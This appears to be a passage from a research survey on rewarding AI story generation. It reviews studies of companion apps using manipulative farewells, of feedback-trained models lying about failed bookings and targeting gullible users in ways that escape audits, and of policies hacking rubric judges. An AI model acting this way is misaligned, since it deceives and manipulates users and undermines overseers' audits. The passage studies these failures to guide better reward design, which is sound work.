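*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 conversations on six popular apps, exchanging four pairs of messages before saying goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was highest on PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) and lowest on Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing,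 used none.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the tactics into six classes. The rarest, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies. They tested the other five on 1,161 people who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app |
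|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Restraining the user, as in "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |

The hint was a one-sentence cliffhanger: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained why they stayed. Most of the other tactics made people angry, which led them to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not expected enjoyment,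 and it worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation.

Part of the difference probably comes from ordinary politeness, because "one more thing" almost requires an answer, unlike "Goodbye and take care." About 43% of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply did so politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. A fairer comparison would include a chatbot that had something useful to add and said it immediately. The researchers had chosen a fixed line for the hint, so the chatbot presumably had to invent something when the user asked, much as an author might write a cliffhanger before deciding how to resolve it.

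The last column of the table matters for training because a company that rewarded long-term retention would discourage clinging and threats but still reward the hint. People recognised every tactic, including the hint, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but the hint didn't make them want to stop using the app.

The study doesn't show where the apps' tactics came from. Preference tuning or rewards for continued use could have produced them, but so could a company's written instructions, the people who create characters on some of the apps, or the possessive lovers in the fiction that models learn from. Chai had published a method for rewarding engagement, yet it used the tactics at the lowest rate of the five apps that used them. A company could test the role of training by comparing the same model's farewells before and after adding an engagement reward, while keeping the instructions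 and characters the same.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Experiments with simulated users show that training on user feedback can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that behaved well in most situations. Other language models played the users and rated its responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Within a few rounds of training, the model told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users to act on harmful impulses when they wanted support for doing so.

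The model also learned to treat users differently. When only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement, it identified them from cues in their background and gave the others appropriate advice. The model writes each reply in response to the conversation so far, so if it can tell from the conversation which users are gullible, it can earn more reward from them without losing any from the others.

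The cues in these simulations were easy to find, because the researchers had asked a language model to add traits suggesting that a user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot. None of the conversations involved fiction. But a serial-fiction app might have readers who reveal that they are lonely or never stop at one chapter, and a model could learn to use cliffhangers only on them. If these readers made up 2% of the total, an auditor who checked one chapter from each of 100 random readers would have a 13% chance of sampling none of them.

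Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others it led the model to manipulate users more subtly. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy, so a low sycophancy score on a test like the one with poems doesn't rule out this kind of behaviour.

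### Curiosity and changed minds

A model that learns to hold readers' curiosity might also become more persuasive. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) studied 963,253 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. They scored every comment for several storytelling features, using classifiers trained on 620 hand-labelled posts and comments. They counted a text as arousing curiosity if it left out details about past events, and as suspenseful if it hinted at future events and delayed the outcome.

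Curiosity had the strongest link with persuasion. An increase of one standard deviation in curiosity multiplied a comment's odds of earning a delta by 1.82, compared with 1.16 for suspense. For a typical comment, that increase in curiosity would raise the chance of a delta from about 1.1% to 2.1%. The effect of surprise is unclear, because it slightly lowered the odds when measured on its full range of scores but raised them when recorded only as present or absent.

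People wrote all these comments between 2013 and 2015, and good arguers may simply tell better stories. A story can also change someone's mind by giving them a relevant reason, which isn't manipulation. But a reward for continued use could favour stories that arouse curiosity, whether or not they contain such a reason. If curiosity itself helps to persuade people, a model trained only to keep them reading could influence their opinions as a side effect.

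### Suspense as a service

People who read thrillers and serials want suspense, so a company that provides it is giving them what they came for. The closest evidence for this defence in AI fiction comes from Gupta and colleagues, who studied 573,453 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share in return for free access. About a third involved fiction, but 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those conversations.

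Many of these users kept asking for the same story. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, on average 42% of a user's requests repeated or closely resembled earlier ones. The figure was 69% for the most active 2% and 85% for the ten most active users. Gupta and colleagues call the most persistent group "infinite story demanders". Some were probably dissatisfied with the results, but the researchers argue that many enjoyed seeing the same story unfold in different ways.

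The most active user returned thousands of times to a scene in which a schoolgirl called Natsuki unexpectedly goes into labour. The user often stopped mid-sentence at the most dramatic moment and left the model to continue. In the printed example, the model resolves the user's cliffhanger by having an ambulance arrive and the baby turn out healthy, so a withheld ending can't explain why this person kept coming back.

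Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a larger release of the same data in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*. They traced 24,291 sets of story requests in which users repeatedly edited an earlier prompt, most often to change, extend or add to the plot. They suggest that these users seem to enjoy the clichés that expert editors remove.

Rewards like Chai's could mis-score this kind of reading. In 94.2% of cases, the edited prompt appeared in a different conversation from the one it was based on. If the first conversation ended after one story, the label for continued chatting would mark that story as a failure, even if the user had loved it and immediately started another version. Requests for a different reply are also ambiguous, since the user may want another story as well as the first, not a replacement as Chai assumed.

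Some heavy users don't approve of their own reading habits. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who described being "extremely addicted" to AI story generators and said they were "hijacking me." For this person, the problem was getting exactly the story they asked for, even without a cliffhanger. Neither study interviewed the users in its data, so nobody knows how many of them would agree.

Chatbots can also weaken a cliffhanger. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan fiction reader who couldn't wait two weeks for each new chapter and had ChatGPT write a version of it in the meantime. The author was hurt, but the reader no longer had to wait in suspense. An app could offer the same freedom by ending every chapter with a button that reveals how the story turns out. Readers who ignored the button would be choosing to wait, which would support the view that suspense serves them. If many pressed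 it and then left, it would mean the app had been keeping readers who only wanted to know the ending.

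## Rewards from experts, reasoning judges and written rules

A developer who doesn't want to train on users' approval needs another source of judgement. Researchers have tried professional editors, who notice faults that most readers miss, and language models that compare stories and output a verdict with reasons. They have also tried written rules, which can forbid things readers enjoy.

### Learning from what editors change

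A reader's choice between two stories doesn't show whether she thinks both are bad. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used edits instead. Their dataset, LAMP, contains 1,282 paragraphs of 150 to 400 words that language models wrote and professional writers revised, with about eight edits each. The revised version counts as the better one, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10.

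Editors corrected faults such as clichés, purple prose (needlessly ornate writing), awkward phrasing, poor sentence structure, a lack of specific detail, and exposition that spells out what readers could infer. In one paragraph about a narrator sitting in a car during a storm, the editor cut a clause in which the rain drums in time with the narrator's heart. The paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after all the edits.

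Chakrabarty and colleagues trained Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRMs) on 1,000 of these pairs. They trained the best version both to predict a paragraph's score and to pick the better of two. They tested it on five sets of pairs, alongside GPT-4o and Pangram, the AI detector from the earlier study of expert and general readers. The table shows how often each system picked the preferred text.

| Texts compared | Source of the preference | WQRM | Pangram | GPT-4o |
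|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous authors and AI imitations | Assumed | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
| Short stories by people and AI | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and their edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Famous authors and students' imitations | Assumed | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot answers | Public votes | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

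The 74.3% average overstates how well the model judges quality. In two of the five sets, the researchers assumed that the famous author's text was better without having anyone compare the pairs. An AI detector, which doesn't measure writing quality, gets a perfect score on the first set. The scores of 72.6% and 80.6% on pairs that experts ranked are more informative.

GPT-4o, at 7.5%, preferred the AI imitation to the famous author more than nine times in ten. In one comparison, a language model judged a passage by Annie Ernaux, about a restaurant where she and her father are treated with contempt, against an imitation that spells out "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judge praised the imitation's emotional depth and called it more poignant. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to state its characters' feelings outright, which is the kind of exposition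 editors cut.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used WQRM to choose among revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on the editors' changes, then marked and rewrote weak phrases, producing 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision WQRM scored highest. WQRM's choice had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original.

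The writers agreed with WQRM on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. When the gap was half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. That could be a problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy's stories for one prompt may all score about the same. Choosing the best of 20 revisions is also much weaker optimization than hundreds of training steps, so the study doesn't show what a policy trained on WQRM's scores would write.

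One of the revised drafts shows how much sentiment can remain after good editing. The narrator, a young writer, gives a first novel to their father, who predicts literary greatness. The father dies, the prediction comes true, and the narrator stands on stage wishing he were there. The original draft ends by calling the father's belief a compass, and WQRM gave it 3.30. The best revision cuts the compass metaphor and ends with "I swear I can still hear him now". It scored 6.84, and the experts also ranked it first.

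The prose is better, but the father is still faultless and his prophecy still comes true. One edit can remove a cliché, but the story would need earlier scenes to earn the grief, and a single paragraph has no room for them. Better prose could even make an unearned effect harder to notice, because clichés are one of the things that make readers suspicious.

### Comparing stories from the same batch

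Ordinary reward models are weak in a different way, because a policy can keep raising its score by exaggerating whatever they reward. *Writing-Zero*, from a team at Alibaba, replaces the score with a comparison. Its judge is a language model that reads two texts, writes criteria suited to the request, critiques both texts and gives each a mark from 0 to 10.

For each prompt, the policy writes a batch of texts, and the method picks one at random as the reference. A text earns +1 if the judge marks it above the reference and −1 otherwise. If the shopping list is the reference and the forgiving letter beats it, the letter earns +1 whether it wins by half a mark or by five, so making it more extreme brings no extra reward in that comparison. The method also discards a batch of 16 texts if 13 or more get the same reward, which limits the influence of an unusually strong or weak reference.

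The team also measured the passages that their models appended to explain or praise their own work. These passages had a mean length of 417 in a policy trained on an ordinary (scalar) reward model and 58 in the policy trained with the new method. Total length was 1,872 for the first policy and 1,292 for the second, so self-justification made up about 22% and 4% of their output, respectively.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the training algorithm changed as well. The scalar-trained policy is also a poor baseline because it had begun to write gibberish, though it still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, the highest of any model in the comparison. A model trained only on example answers averaged 125, so 58 is still an improvement on a model that works properly.

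People also compared a second pair of policies, which had learned from example answers before reinforcement learning. The version trained with the new method won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Comparing texts within a batch doesn't stop a policy from drifting, because the reference changes with it. If every story in a batch ends with a tearful letter, the winner may be the one with the most tearful letter, and the next batch will start from there. The judge's fixed criteria are following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The harmlessness criterion covers pornography, violence and advertising, but not emotional manipulation. The judge also adds its own criteria for each request, so a request for a moving story might well lead it to add a criterion that rewards being moving.

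One printed example is a farewell card for a cat that had lived with its owner for 15 years. The user gave no other details about the cat, and the policy trained with the new method invented memories that would suit almost any cat: afternoons curled up among books, mornings brushing against ankles, and stolen snacks. The card isn't manipulative, since the owner asked for tenderness and can replace the invented memories.

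The policy still added a list of its techniques, including using small details to evoke shared memories. The owner could see from the list how the card was meant to work, so removing it would make the technique less visible to them. Training against such passages makes sense if they are just padding or self-praise.

### A judge that gives its reasons

*Writing-Zero* uses critiques to supply the reasons that a reader's choice leaves out. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from another Alibaba team, also builds a judge around explanations, but specifically for stories. Its system, RLCS, started from more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters recorded only which continuation was better, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the explanations. They kept about 1,400 in which Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriters'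 regardless of which continuation was shown first.

These examples taught the judge to give reasons for its verdicts. Training then continued on the remaining human comparisons and on pairs where several language models agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The explanations are therefore Gemini's guesses at the screenwriters' reasons, and the training scored only the verdicts. The policy doesn't learn from the explanations either. Each of its stories gets +1 or −1 in a comparison with a random story from the same batch, as in *Writing-Zero*. A developer can still read the explanations to see the judge's stated reasons.

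The judge agreed with screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. *Writing-Zero* found the reverse on its creative writing test, where the scalar model scored 64.7% and the judge that wrote critiques scored 57.5%, though the scalar model had learned from far more data. Both teams still got better writing by training with the judge than with the scalar model, which suggests that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward will work in training.

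The RLCS evidence is stronger because more people had a clear preference. In comparisons on 300 prompts, people preferred the RLCS policy's stories 66.8% of the time and those of a policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model 20.9% of the time. When the two policies were trained the same way except for the reward, people preferred the RLCS stories 62.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues list "emotional engagement", coherence and originality among the qualities the judge evaluates. If the judge gives credit for engagement however a story achieves it, training directly rewards the policy for writing forgiving letters. But the instructions they published for labelling pairs with language models don't mention emotion. They cover plot, consistent characters, logic and pacing, plus criteria based on the scene's "core dramatic purpose". If that purpose is a tearful reunion, the labelling model may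 still count tears as a success.

Unlike WQRM, the judge reads the earlier plot, the character profiles and an outline of the next scene, so it could detect that a villain has no motive for suddenly apologizing. The rule on consistent characters should discourage the instant conversions that Baldo and colleagues found. The rule wouldn't discourage idealization, because a mother whose profile describes her as perfect is consistent if she stays that way.

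### Turning written rules into a reward

A developer can write a rule against a technique that readers would miss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the other recent work on rubric rewards share a basic method. A language model checks each criterion and answers yes or no, and the reward adds up the weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

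reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric for the story about the mother's house gives 3 points for moving the reader, 2 for concrete detail, 2 for resolving the conflict, and 1 for avoiding forgiveness the story hasn't prepared for. The letter earns all but the last point and scores 7/8, or 0.88. The shopping list earns everything except the 2 points for resolving the conflict and scores 6/8, or 0.75. The letter therefore gets the higher reward even though the rubric penalizes its unprepared forgiveness.

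*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, in which meeting easy criteria makes up for failing an important one. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only when a text meets all of them. The rubric could give 3 points only if the story moves the reader and earlier events have prepared for the feeling. Without the separate penalty, the letter would score 4/7, or 0.57, and the shopping list 5/7, or 0.71. This reward comes closer than any of the others to distinguishing earned from unearned emotion, if the judge can recognize preparation.

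The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a prominent model released in 2025, partly with written rules. In its announcement, Moonshot describes the main challenge as applying reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can verify, such as writing a research report. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, K2 compares pairs of its own answers on subjective tasks, including creative writing. Its core values are clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction, and its stricter rules forbid opening praise and self-justification.

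The rule on opening praise would stop K2 from starting its reply to the man's forgiving-letter story with "What a devastating ending!" It wouldn't stop the same compliment in the second paragraph, or a favourable assessment that leaves out the story's main problem. The rule on self-justification targets the same appended passages that *Writing-Zero* measured. Both rules concern what an assistant writes about a request or its own work, so neither applies to an unearned feeling inside a story.

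A model that judges its own answers could also reward its own habits. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that DeepSeek avoided language-model evaluation when training R1 because of reward hacking. To address this risk, Moonshot kept updating K2's judge on tasks with checkable answers. That may help the judge apply a stated rule accurately, but passing a software test gives no information about whether a story has prepared for a deathbed scene.

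Other systems write a new rubric for each request, as *Writer-R1* (2026) does for open-ended writing. This can make the rules more relevant, since a comic poem and a ghost story need different ones. It also makes the reward depend on how the user words the request. Someone who asks for "a heartbreaking story" may get a rubric that rewards heartbreak without requiring the story to build up to it.

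### How a policy learns to satisfy a rubric

The best experiments on hacking rubrics come from medicine and science, where a stronger judge can check many of the claims. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

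The judge's most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In another 17.9%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated. Both errors would be serious for a rule about earned emotion. A judge might see the forgiveness and overlook that the story never prepared for it, or imagine a history of affection that the story never gave. Asking about the feeling and the preparation separately, and giving credit only if both answers are yes, should reduce the first error.

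A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

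Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. The same imbalance could easily arise in fiction. "Includes sensory detail" and "shows the character's growth" are easy criteria to write, but nobody can list every way a feeling might be unearned. A policy could satisfy many such criteria by adding a memory, a revelation and a reconciliation, whether or not the story needed them.

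*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, the method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria and scores every answer to a prompt on the same remaining ones. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on steps that omit it, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps its advantage.

Without dropout, the training judge's score in medicine rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropout, which removed about half the criteria, raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. In science, that judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

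Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of leaving criteria out at random. Suppose a story rubric rewards being "moving", "emotionally resonant" and "poignant". If each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together on only one step in eight, so a tearful ending still earns something on the other seven. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which worked better than dropping them separately. In this example, it would remove all three on half the steps.

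Late in training, the policy without dropout mostly filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout kept the answers more varied, which might also help with repeated stories. But it can't add a missing rule, and it doesn't change what the rubric rewards on average. If most of the criteria reward reassurance, most of a random half usually will too.

Other researchers work on the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, whereas Baldo and colleagues' Dynalize adds penalties as new flaws appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) creates a test environment by planting known biases in a judge, and a similar environment could be built for fiction. A developer could secretly give a story judge a slight preference for deathbed forgiveness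 and measure how soon the policy exploited it. The same experiment would show whether dropout or a rule about preparation delayed the exploitation.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Source of the judgements | What earns reward | How unearned emotion could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Professional writers' edits | A high score for one paragraph | The preparation may lie outside the paragraph |
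| *Writing-Zero* | A judge trained on preference pairs | Beating a random text from the batch | The whole batch may become more sentimental |
| RLCS (Li and colleagues) | Screenwriters' choices and language models' agreement | Beating a random story from the batch | The judge may reward engagement however the story achieves it |
| Kimi K2's rules (DigitalOcean) | Written values and prohibitions | Doing better in comparisons of K2's own answers | The rules on praise and justification don't cover a story's emotions |
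| Rubric dropout (Yang and colleagues) | Written criteria for each prompt | Meeting a random subset of them | The rubric may have no criterion for it |

Nobody has tested any of these designs on matched stories with earned and unearned versions of the same feeling. The most promising design would combine the context from RLCS with the grouped criteria from the rubric work. A judge would read everything before a reconciliation, quote the passages that prepared for it, and give credit for the emotion only if it found such passages. Requiring quotations would make it harder for the judge to credit preparation that isn't in the story, and a person could check the quotations quickly.

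### Whether expert taste is just another bias

Using experts can seem to replace the public's prejudices with those of a small profession, and WQRM's results give this objection some support. The model correctly predicted only 51.0% of the public's votes between chatbot answers, so what it learned from editors was almost no help in predicting ordinary users' choices. GPT-4o predicted only 55.4% correctly, so these votes may be hard for any model to predict. Chakrabarty and colleagues also recruited the nine writers who validated WQRM through leading MFA programmes. These writers' agreement with the model shows that it learned a professional standard, but doesn't show that other readers should accept that standard.

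A later version of WQRM was trained partly on literary reputation. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10.0, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. The new model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6. Most of those authors weren't among the five, so the model had learned something general about their prose. But this scoring treats every paragraph by a celebrated writer as excellent, so it would give full marks even to a passage often criticized as sentimental, such as Dickens's death of Little Nell.

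Training could also turn a professional preference into a new formula. If most experts prefer the shopping list to the letter, a policy trained with a weak drift penalty could again write the preferred kind of scene almost every time. In story after story, somebody would grieve by doing an errand. If restraint is used only because it signals seriousness, it can be as unearned as tears.

Written rules have the same problem, because somebody has to choose them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model writes a story rubric meant to help a weak grader match an expert evaluator's scores as closely as possible. If the expert overvalues quiet endings, a successful rubric will overvalue them too. But written rules make such a preference easier to find and dispute, because anyone can read a criterion that gives 3 points for restraint.

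Expert and public taste also overlap more than the objection suggests. When a model fine-tuned on authors' books used fewer clichés, both general readers and experts liked its prose more. An editor who cuts a cliché may therefore be improving the text by the public's standards as well as her own. There is less reason to rely on her when she cuts an open expression of love because she was trained to distrust it.

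The LAMP pairs could help separate edits that remove clichés from edits that remove tenderness. Researchers could sort the edits by type and show general readers the text before and after each one, without saying which version came first. If readers preferred the edited text when clichés were cut but the original when tenderness was cut, a developer could reward the first kind of edit and leave out the second.

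## Rewards for variety, individual taste and later judgement

Ordinary preference tuning pushes every story towards one standard, whether the judges are editors or Reddit voters. That standard is usually based on a judgement made soon after reading. Some researchers have changed what training optimizes. They reward stories for being different, fit a model to one reader's taste, plan how suspense should rise and fall, or delay the rating until the rater knows how things turned out.

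### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung and colleagues added one term to DPO. They define a story's deviation as its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt, using embeddings of meaning, style or both. When readers prefer story A to story B, the error for that pair becomes

δ(A) × (ordinary DPO error)

where δ(A) is the winner's deviation. They rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the most typical story gets 0 and the average is 1.

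Suppose four people write stories about the mother's house. Two write about forgiving letters, and their stories have deviations of 0.20 and 0.25. The story about the shopping list has a deviation of 0.40, and one in which the daughter sells the house without going inside has 0.45. Rescaling gives the four stories weights of 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 2.0. At the start of training the policy is identical to the starting model, so every pair has an ordinary error of 0.69. If readers preferred the shopping list story to the second letter story, its weight of 1.6 raises the error for that pair to 1.11. If they preferred the first letter story to the house sale, its weight of 0 makes the error 0, and the policy learns nothing from that preference.

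The weights often make no difference. Chung and colleagues trained on stories from r/WritingPrompts, where at least half of the prompts had only two stories. Each story in a pair is equally far from the other, so both get a weight of 1, and training on them is the same as ordinary DPO. Any gain in variety has to come from prompts with more stories.

Even so, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way wrote stories that differed in meaning almost as much as the human ones. It scored about as well as GPT-4o on a reward model trained on Reddit votes. Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They found the new model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time, and said it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. They also preferred the new model to one trained with ordinary DPO, by 62% to 26% on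 diversity and 50% to 34% on the best story, but the second difference could be due to chance.

The judges read summaries, so they couldn't assess the prose or see how a story produced its emotional effects. Ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories already produced more variety than GPT-4o, so much of the advantage over GPT-4o came from the training data.

One prompt quotes someone asking a trembling new king, "Why are you shaking, my love?" In three of GPT-4o's four stories, a wife or lover supports a self-doubting king or manager. The new model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and a child who meets spirits while diving. The new model's stories are less repetitive and less reassuring, although the last one seems to leave out the prompt's king.

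### Choosing unusual winners and ordinary losers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, left the DPO formula alone and changed how to choose the pairs. A model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, chooses

- as the preferred text, the most unusual answer with a score of at least r_max − ρ(r_max − r_min)
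- as the rejected text, the least unusual answer with a score of at most r_min + ρ(r_max − r_min)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest scores, and ρ sets how far from them an answer can be. One way to measure how unusual an answer is uses −log π(y), which is higher when the model is less likely to write it.

For example, a model might write five stories about the mother's house:

| Story | Score | How often the model writes it |
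|---|---|---|
| The forgiving letter | 2.0 | Often |
| A neighbour comes to buy the mother's piano | 1.6 | Rarely |
| The shopping list | 1.0 | Rarely |
| The mother returns in a dream | 0.6 | Often |
| The daughter argues with an estate agent | 0.4 | Rarely |

The scores span 1.6 points, so with ρ at 0.3 the preferred story must score at least 1.52 and the rejected one at most 0.88. DivPO selects the piano story as preferred and the dream story as rejected, whereas ordinary DPO would select the letter and the estate agent. The shopping list story scores between the two thresholds, so it can't be either. If its score is low because the reward model overvalues letters, DivPO can't correct the mistake.

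Lanchantin and colleagues report a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality, but they measured this on lists of five keywords for a story rather than complete stories. They also had a model expand the keywords into one-paragraph stories. With ρ at about 0.1, these stories were more diverse than DPO's and similar in quality. Higher values of ρ increased diversity and slightly lowered quality. A reward model supplied all the quality scores.

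In a simpler test, Llama 3.1 invented characters and named more than 10% of them Astrid. When training used the model's latest outputs, distinct first names made up 12% of valid answers with DPO and 52% to 54% with DivPO. Names are an easy case because a program can count them. On Reddit stories, Chung and colleagues found that DivPO added less variety than their own method but often had slightly higher reward scores.

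### Whether variety reduces manipulation

Neither method takes account of why readers liked a story, so the added variety would make stories less formulaic but not more honest. If an unearned twist wins votes, weighting by deviation increases its influence when it is rare. A hundred stories could then each use a different trick, and readers might find these harder to notice because people often recognize a trick by having seen it before.

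A higher diversity score can also reflect superficial changes. *Creative Priming* (2026) found that DARLING, another method of training for diversity, made responses longer and doubled their use of lists, which means that much of the measured variety was in style rather than content. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs can also remain repetitive after training for diversity.

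Researchers have more recently tried other ways to increase variety. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward a whole set of answers using a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ. In the simplest case, a pair of equally good stories with similarity s gets a weight proportional to 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.91 when s is 0.3. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues a base model's training on creative writing before reinforcement learning begins.

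*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) instead teaches a tuned model to write some passages more like a base model. Annotators rated the resulting model's output more creative than that of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. If preference tuning takes anger and surprise out of fiction, as the OLMo results suggest, passages closer to a base model's style might restore some of both. A developer could test this by running the same emotion classifier on the model's stories.

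### Creativity and enjoyment as separate goals

A reader may admire a strange story without enjoying it, or enjoy a familiar one without thinking it original, but a single preference label combines the two judgements. *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, which Sathya, Huang and Cheng presented at a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026, argues that developers should model creativity and enjoyment as separate goals that affect each other.

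For the study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 12 stories of 350 to 450 words in four tones: surreal, melancholic, witty and clinical. Each of 115 readers read one story and immediately rated its creativity and how much they enjoyed it. They then rated 11 features, such as surprise and emotional impact, before rating creativity again.

Creativity and enjoyment were strongly correlated (0.76). But 16 readers found their story creative but not enjoyable, and only four found the reverse. Training on creativity alone could therefore produce stories that some readers admire but don't enjoy, and training on enjoyment alone could favour familiar stories.

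The study is less clear about what drives each rating. Sathya and colleagues conclude that creativity ratings depend on novelty, while enjoyment ratings depend on emotional resonance. But in one analysis, emotional impact predicted creativity four times as strongly as it predicted enjoyment, and in another, resonance was the best predictor of both. These estimates are uncertain because they rely on 11 related features and only 12 stories. If emotional impact does raise creativity ratings, a separate creativity score wouldn't protect against unearned emotion.

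Separate scores would still show developers when one quality rises as the other falls. But a reader could find the forgiving letter both creative and enjoyable, so developers would need a third question to detect manipulation, such as whether the story gave her enough reason to feel as she did.

### Fitting a model to one reader

A single policy can badly underserve a minority, such as the 27 readers in 100 who preferred the shopping list to the letter. A personalized model could write them stories like the shopping list.

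In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to match individual readers' tastes without training a new model for each one. For stories, they first trained 16 versions of a small model, called experts, each on a different reward. Five rewards came from measurements such as length and repetition. A language model supplied the other 11, including empathy, surprise, engagement and avoidance of overwrought prose.

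Readers then choose between pairs of stories. The method estimates how much weight a reader gives each quality, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ((w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₆d₁₆)/τ)

Each w is the reader's weight for one quality, and the weights add up to 1. Each d is the difference between the two stories on that quality, scaled so that the largest difference is 1. A lower τ means the reader chooses more consistently.

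For example, a reader might care about only two qualities, with a weight of 0.7 for empathy and 0.3 for surprise. If story A scores 1 higher than story B on empathy and 0.5 lower on surprise, the weighted difference is 0.55. With τ at 0.5, she chooses A with probability σ(1.1), or 75%.

In practice the method works backwards from her choices to the weights. It starts by treating all 16 qualities as equally important on average, updates that estimate after seeing her choices, and uses the average of the plausible weights. Her personal model combines the experts' parameters in the same proportions:

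personal model = w₁ × expert 1 + w₂ × expert 2 + … + w₁₆ × expert 16

This assumes that giving the empathy expert 70% of the mix produces stories that suit someone who gives empathy 70% of the weight. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true.

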